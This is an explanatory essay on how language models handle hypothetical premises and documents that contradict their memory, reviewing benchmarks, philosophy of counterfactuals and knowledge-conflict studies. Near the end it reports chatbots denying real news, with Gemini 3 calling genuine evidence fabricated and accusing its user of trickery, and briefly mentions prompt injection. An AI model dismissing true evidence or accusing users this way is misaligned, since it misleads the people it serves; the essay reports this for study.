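To answer the question "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model has to recall that the tower is in Paris and override its knowledge that Paris is in France. A syllogism, or a program printed with its rules, requires no such recall because it contains everything the solver needs.

The model has to use its memory selectively here, because it will answer "France" if it always trusts its memory and can't connect the tower to Paris if it ignores it. With swapped operators, by contrast, a model could succeed by following only the printed rules.

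The order in which the model applies the premise and recalls a fact also matters. The question "If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?" is plainly about Paris, so the model can apply the premise before recalling what people speak in Spain. In the Eiffel Tower question, the model must recall where the tower is before it can identify the premise as relevant. Yamin and colleagues consider this the harder case.

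### Four kinds of premise

Yamin and colleagues tested this ability in large models with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In each prompt, they told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked about a further event. The table gives approximate accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The fourth column covers GPT-4o, with and without chain of thought, and the reasoning model GPT-5.

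| Premise | Example | Question | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
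| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 | Higher than before |

A model can answer the first and last kinds of question from memory alone, so high scores on them show only that the premise didn't distract it. The other two kinds require the model to use the premise, and all the models had trouble with both.

A score of 50% could mean that the models used the premise about half the time rather than guessing. If memory gives the wrong answer to every contradicting question, a model that always ignored the premise would score 0%. This interpretation fits Yamin and colleagues' description of answers that switched between remembered facts and supposed ones.

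Fine-tuning GPT-4o with three passes over 160 hypothetical questions with written-out reasoning helped a great deal when the premise added something new, but very little when it contradicted what the model knew. After fine-tuning, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate when the premise was irrelevant, so it may have learned to use the premise whether or not it mattered.

Yamin and colleagues suspect that developers' own training is partly to blame, because it rewards models for agreeing with established facts and discourages speculation.

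### Does the cactus question have one right answer?

The expected answer to the cactus question is presumably "yes", because under the premise rain spreads deserts, and cacti grow in deserts. But someone could accept the premise and still answer "no", because heavy rain rots cactus roots and the premise doesn't change that. Yamin and colleagues describe a contradicting premise as replacing a link in the model's knowledge, but the prompt's only instruction is to assume that one event causes another, and an event can have many effects.

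A little algebra makes the problem clear. Suppose that cacti benefit from desert and suffer from rain:

cactus growth = a × desert area − b × rain

The premise says that rain creates desert, so desert area = c × rain. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

cactus growth = (a × c − b) × rain

Rain promotes cactus growth only if a × c is greater than b. The premise establishes that c is positive but not how large it is, so it doesn't settle the answer.

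Other items probably have the same flaw, because a language model wrote the events. Its instructions for the contradicting premises were to name the opposite of the real effect, with "Cancer -> Longer Life" and "Obesity -> Weight Loss" as examples. If obesity causes weight loss, does it still cause high blood pressure? Yamin and colleagues don't report checking whether people would agree on the answers to such questions.

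The wording of the prompt adds to the uncertainty. The model has to say whether one event "logically" causes another, and a strict reader could reply that eating vegetables doesn't logically guarantee better health. Only the standard prompt includes an invitation to extrapolate beyond the context, so differences between its results and those of the chain-of-thought prompt may not be due to chain-of-thought reasoning alone.

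Ambiguity could also explain why fine-tuning helped so unevenly. Training can teach a model what a question-writer means by "logically cause", but not a consistent answer to questions that lack one. Not all the contradicting items are ambiguous, though. If cancer caused longer life, it would presumably also cause longer retirements. The result is therefore good evidence that models handle these questions inconsistently, but weak evidence that GPT-5 does no better than chance at overriding a fact. Giving the questions to people and keeping only those they agree on would show how much of the failure remains.

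According to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it might be better to reserve the word "counterfactual" for conditionals whose premise the speakers assume to be false. Speakers need not assume this when a premise merely adds something new, as in the example of Timmy and his vegetables, so the word may not fit those conditionals.

### Goodman and Lewis on what stays the same

The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the general problem in 1947. His example was a dry match that nobody struck. If someone had struck it, it would have lit. This follows only if we hold fixed that the match was dry and had oxygen around it. But the match also didn't light, and if we hold that fixed instead of its dryness, we get the absurd result that if someone had struck the match, it wouldn't have been dry.

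Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that would still be true if the premise were true. He recognised that this is circular, because deciding which facts would still be true is itself a counterfactual question. Anyone who edits a false fact into a model's weights faces the same question.

One of Goodman's examples closely resembles the Paris question. If New York City were in Georgia, New York City would be in the South. But if Georgia included New York City, Georgia would not lie entirely in the South. Both premises put the city inside the state, but we interpret the first as moving the city and the second as extending the state's borders.

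In the 1970s, David Lewis proposed that "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. To judge similarity, he first avoids large violations of the laws of nature, then keeps as much of history as possible exactly as it was. The most similar worlds therefore usually match ours until shortly before A, when some small change brings A about. As Pruss explains in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (2003), this usually makes "backtracking" conditionals false. In these conditionals, a change in the present would have required a different past.

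Philosophers dispute whether Lewis's analysis makes later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) argues that it fails to do so in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. The objection applies to Lewis's explanation of why we hold the past fixed, not to the claim that we do.

In the Paris examples, Lewis's rules favour a recent change to the border. The Eiffel Tower is already standing when the border moves, so it ends up in Italy, as expected. But if Paris had only just become Spanish, its people would still speak French, which is not the expected answer to the question about Spain. For them to speak Spanish, Paris would need to have been Spanish for a long time. France then probably wouldn't have held its 1889 world's fair there, and the tower, which Gustave Eiffel's company built for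 that fair, might stand somewhere else. Both expected answers are sensible, but only because people assume, without saying so, a recent border change for the question about the tower and a much older one for the question about language.

The cactus premise is harder to handle because it changes how rain affects land rather than where a city is. Following Lewis, we would look for a world where the laws of nature still hold and rain spreads deserts by some ordinary process, perhaps by washing away soil. Cacti might well do badly on eroded ground under heavy rain, so his account arguably favours "no".

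### Grading the reasoning instead of the answer

If a question has several defensible answers, a tester can grade the explanation. Wang and colleagues collected 611 what-if questions from websites such as Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, kept 220, and wrote a list of requirements for answers to each one. A good answer has to respect the premise and cover the main mechanisms, but it can reach any plausible outcome. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored each answer against the list and checked whether each causal link was clearly stated.

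GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. All six models did better on questions about science and technology than on questions about history and society. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 72.8 for causal links on the science and technology questions and 57.4 on the history and society questions. This makes sense if the hard part is deciding what else would change, since physical laws narrow the possibilities far more than historical knowledge does. Policy questions are mostly of the less constrained kind.

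However, the score for causal links measures only whether the answer expresses a link, not whether that link would hold in the supposed world. This is a serious limitation, because a clear but wrong account of what would change can still score well.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method removes the ambiguity by starting from a causal model, a set of equations that state what determines what. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, apply it to a simple equation:

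y = βx + u

Here x is the cause, y is the outcome, β is the strength of the effect, and u is everything else that influenced the outcome. Suppose each weekly hour of study adds 5 points to an exam score, so β = 5. A student studied 4 hours a week and scored 70. What would she have scored with 6 hours?

1. *Abduction* works out the unobserved part from what actually happened. Since 70 = 5 × 4 + u, u must be 50.
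2. *Action* changes the cause to its supposed value, so x becomes 6.
3. *Prediction* calculates the new outcome with the same u. The score is 5 × 6 + 50 = 80.

The first step, abduction, is easy to overlook. If the average student has a u of 40, the average student who studies for 6 hours scores 70. Someone who skipped abduction and used the average u would conclude that two more hours of study wouldn't have helped this student.

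When there are more variables, the causal model also shows which of them must change. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied for 5 hours a week and scored 78. With tutoring, he would have studied for 9 hours and scored 85. His study time changes because it depends on the tutoring, but his family's income stays the same because tutoring doesn't affect it.

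This gives a clear answer to Goodman's question. We recalculate whatever depends on the change and keep everything else. But someone first has to supply the causal model, and the Paris question doesn't include one.

Language models identify the changed condition in a hypothetical more accurately than the intermediate variables it affects. Yang and colleagues asked models to pick out the variables in a set of logical arguments with altered premises, and graded them by F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly included items. GPT-5 scored 89.8 out of 100 for the changed condition and 83.1 for the intermediate variable. A DeepSeek model scored 86.4 and 73.5. A model that misses the intermediate variable will probably leave it at its old value. For example, if tutoring changes how long a student studies, the model might still assume that a tutored student studies for the original 5 hours.

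Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to carry out Pearl's procedure. Miller and colleagues trained them on sequences of x and y values, each followed by a new x for one of the earlier pairs. The transformers had to estimate β from the examples and infer u without any instructions, and they learned to do this almost as accurately as possible. Versions without attention, the component that lets a transformer copy information from earlier in its input, did not learn it. These networks had no stored facts that contradicted the examples, so the experiment did not test whether transformers can override what they know.

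### CounterBench and its guided procedure

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 1,200 yes-or-no, Pearl-style counterfactual questions written in words. The questions use nonsense names such as "Kelp" and "Ziklo", so memory can't help or interfere. Each question states which of five to nine events cause which others, then asks whether the last event would happen if an earlier one had not. Some questions change two events, nest one supposition inside another, or include a common cause of the changed event and the outcome.

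The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the ten models. CausalCoT is an earlier method that tells the model to write down the causal graph, classify the question and express it formally before answering. CoIn, Chen and colleagues' own procedure, has the model extract the causal links, carry out abduction and action, work forwards one event at a time, and then go back to check every value. The prompt includes worked examples.

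| Model | No special instructions | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |

Without special instructions, most of these models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored about 50%, and some gave the same answer to every question of a given type. With CoIn, which goes through the events one at a time, four of the six got about 90% right. When models used CausalCoT, 86% of their errors came from working out the consequences after they had described the causal links correctly, which helps explain why CoIn improved scores so much.

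However, part of the gain may come from learning what CounterBench means by "causes", which CoIn's worked examples show. Suppose that Kelp causes Ziklo, and Ziklo causes a third event. In CounterBench's equations, an event happens only when its listed causes do, so the third event would not happen without Kelp. But in ordinary English, "smoking causes cancer" doesn't mean that only smokers get cancer. A model could reasonably answer that the third event might still happen, because something else might cause Ziklo.

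The human comparison has the same problem. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% accuracy on 200 of the questions, but they had first received practice examples, detailed guidelines and a discussion of how to interpret the questions. Giving models the same preparation, without CoIn's steps, would show how much the steps add.

Chen and colleagues also tried CoIn on counterfactual questions from another dataset, CLadder, in which some stories agree with common sense and others defy it. CoIn averaged 79.0% with two Gemini models, compared with 64.8% for CausalCoT and 64.2% for ordinary prompting. Whether the story was sensible made little difference. A conflict with common sense may therefore do limited harm when the prompt supplies the causal links. The Paris question is harder in this respect because the model has to supply one of the links itself.

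### Small transformers in an artificial world

In their second experiment, Yamin and colleagues still required models to use memory, but the right answers were unambiguous. They trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by labelled relations. The models saw every individual link and some two-link combinations, comparable to going from a tower to its city and then to its country. The researchers continued training until the models could also work out combinations they had never seen, which showed that they could reliably combine two remembered facts.

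Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions in which a premise replaced only one link. They used three kinds of question in equal numbers. The table gives everyday equivalents, along with the answer a model would get by repeating the place named in the premise.

| Question | Expected answer | Repeating the premise |
|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | Spain (wrong) |
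| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | Italy (right) |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Canada (wrong) |

The models soon learned to repeat the entity in the premise, which gave them high accuracy on questions like the second one, but that accuracy fell as fine-tuning continued. They never learned when to use the premise, and they never did well on questions where it was irrelevant, even though a third of the training questions were of that kind.

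Because fine-tuning on any task can make a model forget earlier knowledge, Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to write out both links of an ordinary factual question. Accuracy reached 100%, so the hypothetical questions were harder to learn than a change of format.

By contrast, when training included the hypothetical questions from the start, accuracy approached 100% even on whichever kind of question the models found hardest. It rose faster when a special token marked the hypotheticals. Yamin and colleagues warn that such training can harm performance on factual questions.

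This success supports an explanation in *Better Think Thrice* (2026) that models struggle because they learn only from factual data, while a hypothetical question requires them to notice the changed condition and infer an outcome that nobody has observed. "Only" is too strong for models trained on ordinary text, which includes many novels, thought experiments and expressions of regret. But most of that text probably doesn't require a model to judge whether a premise matters to a particular question, which is what the small models failed to learn from fine-tuning.

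The small and large models seemed to fail in opposite ways. The small models relied too much on the premise, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 had little trouble with irrelevant premises but often didn't use contradicting ones. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to the large models' training in factual accuracy. The form of the questions may also have contributed, since a model can't answer a yes-or-no question by repeating a name from the premise. Asking GPT-5 open questions like those in the table would test this.

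### Documents that supply every fact

MemoReason, a test by Tighidet and colleagues, doesn't require a model to retrieve any stored facts. It has 1,200 questions about real Wikipedia introductions, each with ten counterparts about invented versions. The prompt tells the model to use only the document. Some questions can be answered with a stated fact, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or some other inference. A third of the questions have answers that change with the invented details, a third have answers that stay the same, and the rest can't be answered from the document.

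All nine models did significantly worse, in the statistical sense, on reasoning questions whose answers changed. The losses were usually largest on inferences that involved neither arithmetic nor dates, where accuracy fell by 7.4 to 15.7 points. When the answers stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse, although the documents were just as unfamiliar. Part of the gap may therefore arise because memory helps models with the real documents, rather than because the invented ones impair their reasoning.

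Even the strongest model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was less accurate on the invented documents. It got 92.3% of all questions right, compared with 95.7% on the real ones, which means it made 78% more errors.

Few of the models' wrong answers on the invented documents were the real-world answers. A model may have nothing to remember about a made-up name like "Velanthor", so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate of remembered answers was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

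But these rates understate copying. Tighidet and colleagues calculated the share of each question's errors that matched the real-world answer, then averaged those shares over all questions, counting questions with no errors as zero. With real names kept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 307 errors on the reasoning questions, and its rate of 2.8% is compatible with copying in about 3% to 28% of them. The rates of 1.0% to 3.2% for fully invented documents fit the same method of averaging, so they aren't simple shares of errors either. Even on the least favourable reading, though, fewer than one in five of any model's errors on those documents were remembered answers.

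### Why both studies can be right

Yamin and colleagues found that models often revert to their stored knowledge, while Tighidet and colleagues found that models seldom answer from it. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both groups tested, and differences between the tests can explain most of the apparent disagreement.

MemoReason and the cactus question differ mainly in what the model has to recall. In MemoReason, the document contains every fact needed, so a model can ignore its memory. The cactus question doesn't allow this, because the model must recall where cacti grow but set aside part of what it knows about rain. Once it starts retrieving facts about rain and deserts, it is likely to retrieve the one it should override too.

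MemoReason offers some evidence that conflict with what a model remembers lowers scores only slightly when the document supplies everything the model needs. Mixing real and invented details should produce more conflict than replacing everything, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% with 80% of the details replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. Six of the seven models tested scored higher with full replacement than at their lowest point, but only by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and Tighidet and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a real effect. A document that contradicts what the model remembers and also omits information it needs may be harder to reason about.

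MemoReason's answers are usually names, numbers or dates, so each question has many possible wrong answers, only one of which is the remembered answer. Yamin and colleagues' yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer each, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures how many of the errors came from memory.

A tester could settle much of this by taking a MemoReason document with its real names, changing one fact, and deleting another that the model is known to remember. To answer a question that depends on both facts, the model would have to accept the changed fact and recall the deleted one, as in the Paris example. A wrong answer would show which of the two steps had failed.

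## Documents that contradict what the model remembers

MemoReason instructs the model to use only the document, so the model doesn't have to choose between the document and what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge). Most documents come without that instruction. When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds become part of its prompt, and some will contradict its parametric knowledge because they are wrong or because the world has changed since training. Tests of these knowledge conflicts measure whether the model's answers follow the document or its parametric knowledge.

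### How a knowledge-conflict test works

Xie, Zhang and colleagues illustrate their test with the question of who is chief scientist at Google DeepMind. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), they proceed as follows:

1. *Ask without a document.* The model answers "Demis Hassabis" and writes a passage supporting that answer. This counts as what it remembers, whether or not it is true.
2. *Write a contrary passage.* The testers change the answer to "Jeff Dean", and ChatGPT makes up a passage in which he holds the post.
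3. *Check both passages.* Another model confirms that each passage supports its answer. The testers drop the question if the model changes its mind after reading its own passage, since its memory evidently wasn't firm.
4. *Ask again with the contrary passage.* The model chooses between Hassabis, Dean and "uncertain".

The usual measure is the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = remembered answers ÷ (remembered answers + answers from the passage)

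Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving the remembered answer 20 times, the passage's answer 50 times and some other answer 30 times. Its ratio is the share of remembered answers among the first two kinds, which is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the 30 other answers, so a model can have a low ratio and still give many answers that match neither its memory nor the passage.

The passage usually contains the answer in so many words. A model can therefore follow it by copying, without working out any consequences.

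### Why two studies seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, swapped names in passages to make them contradict what the model remembered. In a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany".

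The researchers tested T5, an older Google model that they had trained to answer questions from passages, and counted only questions it got right with the original passage. With the altered passage, T5 still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and up to 75% of the time after training on questions about news articles. Larger versions relied on memory more. On familiar questions, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

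Xie and colleagues found almost the opposite in eight newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. On questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9% when they were given two passages that contradicted their memory and none that supported it.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the passages were written. Xie and colleagues also tried name-swapping, and the same models that accepted fluent passages often answered from memory when only a name had been swapped. One swapped passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where the monument still points to Washington. Fluent passages don't contain such leftover clues. For example, one gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the government's website and places the royal palace there.

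The two studies also measured different kinds of memory. Longpre and colleagues' model relied on memory mostly for questions like those in its training set, with a ratio of 29.5% on the training questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. Much of what seemed to be reliance on knowledge of the world was therefore reliance on answers from recent training. T5 had also been trained on passages that a search system retrieved, some of which didn't contain the answer. The worse those passages were, the more the model later ignored the text, which is reasonable when documents are unreliable.

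Models became much less receptive to a contrary passage when Xie and colleagues also gave them one that supported their memory. With one passage on each side, the memorization ratio, which measures how often a model keeps its remembered answer over the contrary one, rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4's ratio was still 50.3% with two contrary passages and one supporting passage. Given the same passages in a different order, Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second.

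### Length, repetition and the wording of the question

Coherence may not be the only reason fluent passages persuade, because they are also longer than a single swapped sentence and often repeat the false answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) separated some of these influences in 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its basic prompt was an unsupported false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:".

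Replacing the bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Adding length alone affected models differently. When 128 tokens about plant cells separated the false sentence from the question, the share of false answers from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 29% to 93%, but the same kind of filler made some Qwen and Ministral models answer from memory more often. The passage's coherence, or at least its support for the claim, therefore seems to matter in addition to its length.

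Larger models again relied more on memory, partly because they know more. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test even without a conflicting statement, so when they followed a false statement about an author, they had no remembered answer to override. Facts about capitals and official languages are a fairer test because most of the models knew them.

The form of the question mattered more than most of these factors. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question-and-answer format with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" shifted the rate of remembered answers by 95 points, though the paper's abstract puts the largest such effect at 80. A ratio from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles conflicts in general. Further training after the initial training on text made Qwen3 models rely less on memory, but it made the instruction-following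 Ministral models rely on it more.

### When the task decides which source should win

In all these tests, it may be unclear which source the model is supposed to use. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) specified the source by presenting the same conflict with different instructions. One of their questions asks for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, an Indian fishing village. The model's answer from memory is fishing, but according to a passage in the test, many residents work in IT, medicine and other fields. The correct answer is IT and the other fields listed if the instruction is to use only the passage, and fishing if the instruction is to ignore the passage and use the model's own beliefs.

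Sun and colleagues also varied how believable the passage was. A plausible passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to the planet's gravity, while an implausible one attributes them to a dance party. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the open model Qwen2.5-14B under both instructions. It also shows accuracy for GPT-5.2, which a later version of the paper added, under the instruction to use its own knowledge.

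| Passage | Qwen, use the passage | Qwen, use own knowledge | GPT-5.2, use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 87.4 | 76.7 | 89.2 |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 70.2 | 25.7 | 33.7 |
| Contradicts it implausibly | 41.6 | 48.4 | 71.8 |

GPT-5.2 lost 55.5 points when it had to ignore a plausible contradiction, but only 17.4 when the contradiction was absurd. It evidently had the knowledge and could disregard a passage, but did so less reliably when the passage was believable.

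That loss may partly reflect how the answers were scored. Each question has more than one acceptable answer, and Sun and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it matched the model's prior belief. A model that switched its answer about Kodimunai didn't follow the instruction, but its new answer wasn't necessarily false. The prompt also invited models to list every correct choice, so some may have lost the point by naming both occupations. That probably isn't the main cause, at least for Qwen, which still fell from 86.9 to 32.0 on a score that gives partial credit for such answers.

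For hypotheticals, the 41.6% in the table is the more troubling result. Qwen did worse when the passage was absurd, as the premises of hypotheticals often are, even though the prompt told it to answer only from the passage. Discounting unlikely statements is good judgement when weighing evidence, but in a hypothetical it leads a model to discard the premise.

Adding an explanation to a plausible passage raised Qwen's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% when the model was supposed to use the passage, but lowered its accuracy from 25.7% to 4.1% when it was supposed to use its own knowledge. Repeating the passage raised accuracy about as much in the first case and lowered it less in the second, but neither method helped the model distinguish the two tasks.

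The same conflict can cause errors when a language model grades the answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade a reply to the question of whether people can treat toothache at home. The reply said they can, correctly following a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it had been told not to check facts. A model grading answers to hypothetical questions could make the same mistake.

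### Three situations, five recent models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed up three situations. When a model is given a single document, the document's quality matters most. When the model's own answer competes with the document, how well the model knows the fact matters most. When the instructions name a source, the instructions matter most.

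The test used one-sentence documents, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model followed the false sentence. The first two columns cover about 450 questions and the last two cover 100.

| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
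|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The instructions had by far the largest effect. Changing them took GPT-5.5 from always following a sentence to almost never following the same sentence. Llama and DeepSeek were much worse at disregarding it.

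Once a model had given its own answer, it was less likely to accept a false statement about a well-known subject than about an obscure one. GPT-5.5 then accepted 94.6% of false statements about the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about the most popular. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither the false answer nor the remembered one, so its 53.4% figure doesn't mean that it answered from memory in all the other cases.

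The high figures in the first column include many cases where the models had no correct memory to give up, since the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. But four of the five followed at least 94% of the false sentences about the most popular subjects, where their memory should be best.

The explanations for the other columns are not conclusive. The prompt that followed the model's own answer began with "New source disagrees", which alerted the model to the conflict as well as reminding it of what it had said. The instruction for the model to use its own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors. Jeripity Venkata didn't vary the quality of the documents, so the main evidence for the claim about single documents is still Xie and colleagues' comparison.

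GPT-5.5's 6.1% is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's large loss on a similar instruction. The newer model may be better at this, but the tests also differed. A single sentence about a film's director is easier to disregard than a believable passage about a contested question, and Sun and colleagues' prompt did not warn of errors.

### How memory and document compete inside the network

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. In the prompt about Poland, some heads copy from the word "London", which raises its score as the next word. Others pass on what the network has retrieved about Poland, which raises the score of "Warsaw". The network adds up these contributions and outputs the answer with the higher total.

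Researchers call the two kinds context heads and memory heads. Zhuoran Jin and colleagues identified both in 2024. According to Sun and colleagues, Jin's team resolved conflicts by disabling or altering selected heads. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the network's state after each layer into scores for the two answers. They found that one answer scored clearly higher only in the second half of the network, by which point the network has processed both the false statement and the question.

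Context heads and memory heads are less neatly divided than their names suggest. Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong found in 2025 that a slight change in the degree of conflict can turn a context head into a memory head, or the reverse. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, the same work showed that the effects of altering several heads don't add up. A likely reason is that a head specialises only partly. It copies from the words it matches most strongly, and a small change to the prompt can change which words those are. If the head carries some information from both the context and memory, that change may be enough to switch its overall effect from one answer to the other.

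Besides using attention heads, each layer also transforms the information at every word separately, and many researchers believe that this step stores most facts. But Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that removing most of the neurons from the layers her group examined hardly changed the model's predictions. It is therefore hard to say exactly where the model stores the memory that competes with a document.

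Some interventions avoid the question by working on the model's output. One is context-aware decoding, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. It runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

Suppose "Warsaw" scores 6 with the document and 9 without it, while "London" scores 5 and 1. The model would normally answer "Warsaw", which has the higher score with the document. With α set to 1, Warsaw's adjusted score is 12 − 9 = 3 and London's is 10 − 1 = 9, so the model gives the document's answer, "London". The method doesn't change an answer's score if the document had no effect on it, which is what selective retrieval requires. But it amplifies every influence, including distracting ones. If the premise that New York is in Canada slightly raises the score of "Canada" in a question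 about the Eiffel Tower, the method will raise it further.

Retraining can also make a model rely on the document instead of its memory. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to T5's training data, and its memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The model also became more accurate on unfamiliar questions with unaltered passages. The drawback is that it learned to repeat a passage's errors, such as the claim that Taiwan fought the United States in 1917.

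In a comparison Augenstein describes, the best technique depended on the model and the task. The techniques ranged from prompts to changes inside the network. She also reports that artificial tests overstate how often models reject a document, because strong conflicts are rare in the pages that real searches return.

### Chatbots that refused to believe the news

Conflicts between a document and a model's memory can matter even if they are rare, especially when the document is right. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before Google released it. Storyboard18 reported that the model insisted the year was 2024, the last year its training text covered. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results from 2025, but it called them fabricated and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation. *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search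 Corrects Its Confusion*, in The Hans India, quotes him as saying that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". He had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool, and it accepted the date once he turned the tool on.

Gemini's behaviour looks very different from the test results, in which models accepted almost any sentence they were shown. One difference is that Gemini had already committed to 2024 before it saw the evidence, and in Jeripity Venkata's test, committing to an answer made most models more resistant. A commenter on the online post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or false claims in a document, might be partly responsible. A model trained to resist such attacks may also reject real news.

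A better-known case involved no documents. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that the claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". WIRED attributed such errors to the date when the models' training data ended. CJR disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), because ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later by searching the web. Its developers could hardly have retrained it in that time, so it more likely hadn't searched when first asked.

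But failing to search explains only why ChatGPT lacked the news, not why it denied it. A model whose training ended in 2024 will have learned that Maduro was president then, but that doesn't contradict a report that he lost power in 2026. The model should have responded that it had no information about recent events.

Augenstein's group compared facts that never change with facts that change over time or depend on a point of view, and found that documents more easily changed models' answers about the unchanging ones. One possible reason is that training text contains several answers to a question such as who holds an office, and all of them compete with the document. Ideally, models would be most willing to update facts that change, but they may resist those updates too much and accept false claims about fixed facts too readily.

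### Believing a document and accepting a premise

Whether a model should follow a false statement depends on why the statement is in the prompt. The table gives the sensible answer to "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" after three openings.

| Opening | Sensible answer |
|---|---|
| Suppose that Paris is in Italy. | Italy |
| I found a leaflet which states that Paris is in Italy. | France |
| Answer only from this leaflet, which states that Paris is in Italy. | Italy, if the model may assume that the tower is in Paris |

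A memorisation ratio of zero would be ideal after the first opening, but after the second it would suggest that the model is gullible. Knowledge-conflict tests therefore can't measure how well a model handles hypotheticals unless we know how it interpreted the false statement. A model may follow the statement because it believes it, because the user asked it to, or because it copies whatever is nearest to the question.

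The reason a model answers "Italy" affects what it says next. If the user then asks how to get to the Eiffel Tower, a model that only supposed that Paris was in Italy will direct them to France, but one that believed it may not. A model that merely copied the answer from the premise will fail earlier, at the first question whose answer isn't written there.

A model makes the opposite mistake when it treats a supposition as a claim to check, for example by replying "Paris is actually in France" when asked to suppose that it isn't. Stronger defences against misinformation could make this more common, just as training a model to trust documents could make it more likely to accept false claims. Developers can't fix both problems by setting one fixed balance between memory and prompt, because the right balance differs from one sentence to the next.

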